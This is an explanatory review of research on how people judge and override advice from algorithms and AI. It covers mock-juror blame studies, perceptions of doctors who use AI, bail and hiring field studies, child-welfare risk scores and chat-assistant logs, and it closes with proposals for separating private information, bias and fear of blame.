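Mock jurors lose nothing by condemning an imaginary doctor, but in the experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people had to pay to punish real decision makers. The decision makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a programme that offsets carbon emissions. Most of them first read advice to choose one of the two options, written by either a person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Then 633 US adults could each spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision maker, who lost three points for each one spent. The researchers paid out the results for a randomly chosen tenth of these adults.

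On average, people spent 5.4 points on punishing someone who had kept everything without receiving advice. They spent 4.3 if the person had been advised to keep everything, and 6.1 if the person had ignored advice to share. Even people who shared received slightly more punishment if they had ignored advice to be selfish (2.2 points) than if they had received no advice (1.9). Whether the advice came from the AI or a person made no significant difference.

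People therefore seem to blame bad behaviour slightly less when it follows advice and more when it goes against advice, even when real money is at stake. These results are only indirect evidence about doctors, because choosing to be selfish is different from making an honest mistake. But they suggest that the extra blame for rejecting an AI's recommendation may have less to do with AI than with a general dislike of people who ignore advice.

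### The cost of seeming to need help

Most medical decisions end without harm or a lawsuit, but patients and colleagues still form opinions of the doctor. In studies of these opinions, people often judge doctors more harshly simply for using AI.

In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, most of them physicians, to rate a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. They rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 if the doctor had not used generative AI, 4.99 if the doctor had used it only to verify the decision, and 3.79 if the doctor had used it as the main tool for the decision. Ratings of overall competence followed the same pattern.

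The low rating of 3.79 may partly reflect a reasonable belief that doctors should not let generative AI take the lead, but that does not easily explain why doctors who used it only as a check were also rated almost a point lower. The same clinicians rated generative AI 4.30 out of 7, or somewhat useful, for making accurate assessments, so they could evidently value the tool and still think less of a colleague who used it. The survey dates from August 2024, and such attitudes may have softened as AI has become more common.

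Members of the public penalised doctors less for using AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. Some versions mentioned that the doctor used AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration. Participants rated the doctor's competence at 3.85 out of 5 without any mention of AI and 3.66 when the advertisement mentioned AI for diagnosis. Their willingness to make an appointment fell further, from 3.61 to 3.16. Mentioning AI for administration also lowered the ratings, so participants cannot have been reacting only to doctors handing over their medical judgement.

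Studies found this penalty before modern AI. *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes and colleagues, 2007) reports four experiments with students, patients in a clinic's waiting room and medical students. Participants always rated the doctor who used no aid highest for diagnostic ability. Medical students rated this doctor above even one who had followed the aid's recommendation. Pezzo and Pezzo found something similar in an experiment with 59 undergraduates. Using an aid made a bad outcome look less bad, but also made a good outcome reflect less well on the doctor.

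One likely reason is that observers give the computer some of the credit. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026) describes a "social evaluation penalty" in workplaces, where people assume that colleagues who use AI have put in less effort, and rate them as less competent and motivated. The freelancers in Almog's experiment marked down other workers for relying on AI even though they had just been through the same kind of assessment.

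In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, however, participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. One said they would think more highly of a doctor who used it, depending on its purpose. These patients were talking about doctors they knew, whereas Reis and colleagues' participants saw only an advertisement. Knowing a doctor for a long time may well outweigh a small penalty for using AI. People asked directly may also give a more considered answer than their first impressions would suggest, so the two findings are compatible.

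### Liability and reputation together

Doctors often face less blame for malpractice if they follow an AI's advice, but doing without the AI can be better for their reputation. Blame and reputation can affect different decisions, because choosing whether to consult an AI is separate from choosing whether to follow its advice. A doctor who can choose whether to consult it may decide not to in order to protect her reputation, just as the physician in Dai and Singh's model may avoid consulting the AI to limit her liability.

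A radiographer whose hospital runs the AI on every image cannot choose whether to use it. Her colleagues know that everyone uses it, so they can infer little about her from its use, but the record will show whether she overrode it. Fear of a lawsuit should mostly push her towards the AI's answer when it reports a fracture. Concern for her reputation would push her the other way mainly if her colleagues or managers could see how often she changed her report, as the HR specialist could in Almog's experiment.

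Forming a judgement before consulting the AI reduces both kinds of penalty. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, and clinicians thought better of a doctor who used AI only to verify a decision. A doctor who cares what others think therefore has good reason to decide first and use the AI as a check, which is the "trust, but verify" approach that clinicians describe in interviews. But people with an opinion to defend tend to discount advice, so by encouraging doctors to decide first, accountability could lead them to override the AI more often, even if nobody would blame them for following it.

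### From mock jurors to real ones

Mock jurors read a short summary or watch a recording and decide alone, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and have to reach a verdict together. Deciding together could enlarge the differences between experimental conditions. Suppose juries usually reach the verdict that most of their members favored at the start. If each of 12 jurors has a 73% chance of siding with the patient, a majority will initially favor the patient in about 92% of juries, compared with 39% if each juror's chance is 50%. A 23-point gap between individuals would therefore become a gap of more than 50 points between juries. Expert testimony could also shrink the gap, for instance by explaining how often the AI raises false alarms.

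Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, although lawyers consider the likely verdict when they negotiate a settlement. There are still too few real cases involving medical AI to compare with the experiments. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) add in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* that liability also influences the hospitals that introduce AI tools and the companies that develop them. A hospital's own rules may matter more to a doctor than what a jury might think.

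Doctors' decisions depend on how they expect jurors to judge them, and even accurate evidence about jurors would not show what doctors expect. Pezzo and Pezzo asked their medical students to predict how a layperson would judge each doctor. The students judged the doctors more leniently than the undergraduates did, but they predicted the undergraduates' answers accurately. This is some evidence that future doctors did not have an exaggerated fear of public blame, at least for the decision aids of 2006.

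Doctors' expectations can also change with experience. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, some British radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with a system for prioritising chest X-rays, but soon felt comfortable overriding it and came to believe that it would not increase their liability. If British courts judged as Bernstein's American participants did, that belief would be too optimistic whenever the system was right, and these radiologists would be overriding the AI because they feared blame too little.

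## Records of AI advice in use at work

Judges, recruiters and child-welfare workers often receive advice from algorithms at work, and their employers keep records of the advice, the decision and sometimes the outcome. Researchers can use these records to study how people treat advice when the consequences are real. Most tools in the best studies are simple scoring systems rather than modern AI, and the records rarely include what anyone thought of the tool.

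### Bail in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. After each arrest, a court officer telephoned a judge with details of the case, and the judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. A checklist gave the defendant a score from 0 to 24 for the risk of missing court or committing a new offence. Judges could hear whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but not the score.

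In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, which was about 90% of defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". Officers worked out the risk level the same way before and after the law, so the recommendation gave judges almost no new information about a defendant. If judges used the algorithm only for information, their decisions should have stayed much the same.

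The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by about half, from 31% to about 46%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Some of the increase may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges had already considered the risk level in about 80% of cases. Once the remaining cases are accounted for, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the cut-off for high risk. Ozer and colleagues put this increase at about 50%, but they were citing an earlier version of the study.

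Albright suggests that judges expected to share the blame. In an interview for McKay (2025), *Who decides?*, Albright said that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". If so, the law reduced F in the blame calculation, the extra blame for an error made by following the advice. When defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, judges must have already known that the risk was low, so they could learn almost nothing from the risk level. Lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, which supports Albright's explanation.

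These results are good evidence that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the information it gave them, but they don't show that judges followed it to avoid blame. Judges who followed the recommendation also didn't have to give a reason. Some may have deferred to the legislature, or taken the law as a guide to how much risk the public would accept. In the abstract on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright writes only that the recommendations may have changed "the cost of certain decisions", which could include the effort of explaining an override.

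Judges who expected the public to blame them less may also have been wrong, since Ozer and colleagues found that people did not blame a judge less for following an algorithm. But a state law may protect judges from blame better than software alone, and judges may care more about blame from the press or their colleagues than from the average member of the public.

Even after the law took effect, judges still required money bail from roughly half of the defendants recommended for leniency. Albright measured how judges responded to the recommendations, not whether they were wrong to override them.

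### Judging an override when nobody sees the alternative

When a judge detains someone whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. Researchers can't estimate this from released defendants alone, because judges released those who seemed less risky.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that a defendant misses court or is arrested again before trial. This gave the researchers a clear standard of accuracy. Cases were also assigned almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants.

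Suppose a judge releases 80% of her defendants, and 18% of those released commit misconduct. For a fair comparison, the algorithm should also release 80%, choosing those with the lowest risk scores. The judge detained some of these low-scoring defendants, so we don't know how they would have behaved if released, but other judges released more of the same group. If misconduct is 13% when judges release 80% of the low-scoring group and 14% when they release 90%, the trend suggests it would be about 15% if they released everyone in the group. This judge's overrides have raised misconduct from about 15% to 18%.

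Comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from strictness. A strict judge may override the algorithm often because she accepts less risk than its designers did. But if she ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm, the defendants she releases will have the same misconduct rate as those the algorithm would release at her release rate.

Overrides in this city increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have, but this figure is much less certain. In the 2022 version of the study, it ranged from 41% to 92% depending on the estimation method. It fell to 8% when the researchers counted defendants as released only if they did not have to pay bail, although nearly all the judges still did worse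 than the algorithm. Some judges may therefore have ranked defendants reasonably well but misjudged who could afford bail.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the better judges made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Some overrides were therefore well founded, and a hospital or court that banned them all would lose the sound overrides its best decision makers make.

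### What the court records suggest about fear

The comparison at equal release rates also limits how much fear of blame can explain. A judge who fears a scandal may detain more people, but if she still releases the lowest-risk defendants, she will do no worse than the algorithm at her release rate. The extra misconduct comes from ranking defendants badly, which looks more like an error in assessing risk. Fear could still distort the ranking if it led judges to detain certain defendants, such as those whose crimes would attract publicity.

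According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. These rates are hard to interpret, because a judge who feared blame for releasing dangerous defendants should override recommendations to release more often than recommendations to detain.

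These rates depend heavily on what counts as an override. The algorithm never recommended money bail, but judges imposed it in about 47% of cases. Angelova and colleagues count defendants who paid it as released, while Albright counts any money bail as a harsh decision. Even if all the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining (16% of cases) received money bail, judges must also have imposed it on more than a third of those it recommended releasing. By Albright's definition, then, judges overrode lenient advice much more than 12% of the time.

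Elections provide a more direct test of accountability. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. Public scrutiny therefore seems to have made judges more likely to follow the algorithm's harsh advice, without noticeably improving their decisions. But a judge who wanted to look tough before an election might have detained more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm.

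After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such reaction. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright points out that such a case could also increase public scrutiny of lenient judges, making release riskier for them. The court records can't show which explanation is right.

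### Hiring against a test

Hiring managers' overrides also tended to make results worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm rated applicants green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low), but managers could hire whomever they preferred. The data covered 445 managers, who made about 91,000 hires after the test was introduced.

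Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating while passing over someone with a higher one. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the workers' time in the job was 6% to 7% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Time in the job is a reasonable measure of success here because training was expensive and half of all workers left within about 99 days.

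At the firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers. They checked this because managers might have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster.

The same firms later hired some of the applicants whom managers had first rejected, so the researchers could also compare how long they stayed. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but this difference was too uncertain to mean much. The comparison covers only rejected applicants who were still available and whom a manager eventually wanted, so it may not apply to everyone who was rejected.

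The firms' data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overridden the test. Hoffman and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same location who had similar applicants, but they could not eliminate it.

They conclude that managers often made exceptions because they were biased or mistaken. Bias here includes preferring certain kinds of people, which is different from giving one's own judgement too much weight. Fear of blame seems a less likely motive, because a manager who followed the test could point to the green rating if the worker left the job early. But the data do not show what the managers' bosses expected.

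### Child-welfare workers and wrong scores

Overrides can also correct a tool's mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect where a technical fault had caused the tool to display some incorrect risk scores. The workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

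This kind of fault helps researchers because it changes the advice without changing the family. Suppose two reports both display a score of 10, but the correct scores are 5 and 15. Workers who relied only on the displayed score would be equally likely to investigate either report. If they are more likely to investigate the second, they must be using other information. The correct score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a decision was right.

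GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes another possible benefit of overrides, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. If workers had always followed the tool, they would have investigated 68% of Black children and 50% of white children. Workers who saw the tool's advice but made the final decision investigated 50% and 43% respectively, reducing the gap from 18 percentage points to 7. These figures show that discretion made treatment more equal, but they don't show whether the workers chose the right families to investigate.

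Neither study can show what the workers were thinking. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) came closer in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* by analysing transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment and decided which to investigate. In randomly selected meetings, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

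The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores, but discounted those in the middle and those that differed from their own assessment. They explained the differences by saying that the tool put too much weight on a family's history or lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, and no sign that workers opposed such tools on principle.

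The workers seem to have shown confirmation bias when they discounted a score because it disagreed with their own view, but they also had a reasonable objection. The score predicted whether a child would eventually be removed from home, while the team had to decide whether the current report needed investigating. A family with a long history could have a high score even if the new report was trivial.

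The transcripts are better evidence of workers' reasons than later interviews, because the workers gave those reasons while deciding. But they were speaking in front of colleagues and a camera, so they may have kept quiet about a fear of blame.

### Hospitals

Medicine has less evidence from everyday use. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies published up to February 2025. Of the 20 that evaluated a system's performance or use, only eight tested it live or prospectively, while seven relied entirely on old data. A test on old data can measure a system's accuracy, but not how often doctors would override it.

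Low use of a system may also have little to do with trust, bias or blame. Saleem and colleagues found that adoption depended more consistently on whether a system fitted into existing records and routines, and whether clinicians had been involved, than on accuracy alone. A doctor who has to open a separate program to see the advice may never look at it, and some of her decisions will then look like overrides.

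Saleem and colleagues also point out that doctors can work through a traditional risk score in their heads, see why it does not suit a particular patient, and justify departing from it, but can't do this with a model that combines hundreds of factors. This complicates the accountability explanation. Earlier interviews suggested that doctors hesitate to follow advice they cannot explain, but an opaque model also makes it harder for them to explain why they ignored its advice.

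The closest large-scale evidence is about written guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and co-authors, who found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, were not justified by anything measurable in how patients responded to treatment. They also cite Finkelstein and co-authors, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do. This might reflect expertise, and fear of a lawsuit is unlikely to explain why a doctor departs from a guideline in her own treatment.

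Overriding good advice does more harm as AI improves. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, an AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, the AI was right in 80% of the more typical emergency cases and the physicians were right in 47%.

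### Conversations with chat assistants

Chat assistants produce far more records than courts or hospitals, but those records contain less information about decisions. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. They used an AI model to sort these replies by whether the user asked for evidence or confirmation, disputed the answer, or carried on without visibly doing either.

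Users checked or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies. This figure doesn't measure how often they overrode the advice, because a user may ask "Are you sure?" and then follow it, or may move on to another question after deciding to ignore it. Biswas and Lin also did not establish which answers were correct, so the figure can't show whether the answers users questioned were wrong.

The logs do not record whether people privately trusted an answer, whether they searched other websites, or what they later decided. The analysis required a reply, so it excluded users who left after reading an answer. Users may often check answers elsewhere, since 31.9% of the answers referred to research, experts or another authority but only 1.33% included a full web address. The people in these collections had also chosen to share their conversations, so they may differ from other users.

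The logs are of little help in explaining why people override systems they trust, because different reasons would look the same in them. A user who disputes an answer may distrust the assistant, know the subject well, or have to defend the result to a manager.

### Separating private information, bias and fear

The same problem affects all these records. None of these studies matched individual decisions with a measure of stated trust, and the decision maker may have known something that the system did not. Researchers can still narrow down the motive by looking at when people override and what happens afterwards:

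| Pattern in the records | If people have private information | If people are biased towards their own view | If people fear blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people override more than others | They get better results | They get worse results | They often get worse results |
| The tool displays a wrong score by accident | More overrides | Little change | Little change |
| An authority endorses the advice but adds no information | Little change | Little change | Fewer overrides |
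| Public scrutiny increases | Little change | Little change, unless people think harder | A shift towards the choice that is easier to defend |

The hiring study used the first pattern, the hotline study the second, Albright the third and the election study the fourth. None of these patterns is conclusive. People who override more may have harder cases, which is why the near-random assignment of judges was valuable. An endorsement may also persuade people that the advice is good. The same person can have useful private information about some cases and be biased or afraid in others.

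Workplaces could make such records much more informative by adding a few details. Suppose a hospital records a radiographer's first reading before she sees the AI's result. When the two disagree, the hospital asks her how likely each is to be right, and later establishes the correct diagnosis. If she gives her own reading a 70% chance and is right in 70% of such cases, her overrides are justified. If she is right in only 40%, she is making appraisal errors. If she gives the AI a 70% chance and still keeps her own answer, she is making an intent error.

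The hospital could test whether fear of blame caused the intent errors by varying whether managers see how often each radiographer changes her reading, as Almog did with freelancers. It should ask her about accuracy before telling her who will see the record. Asking the questions in only a random sample of cases would also show whether being asked changes her decisions.
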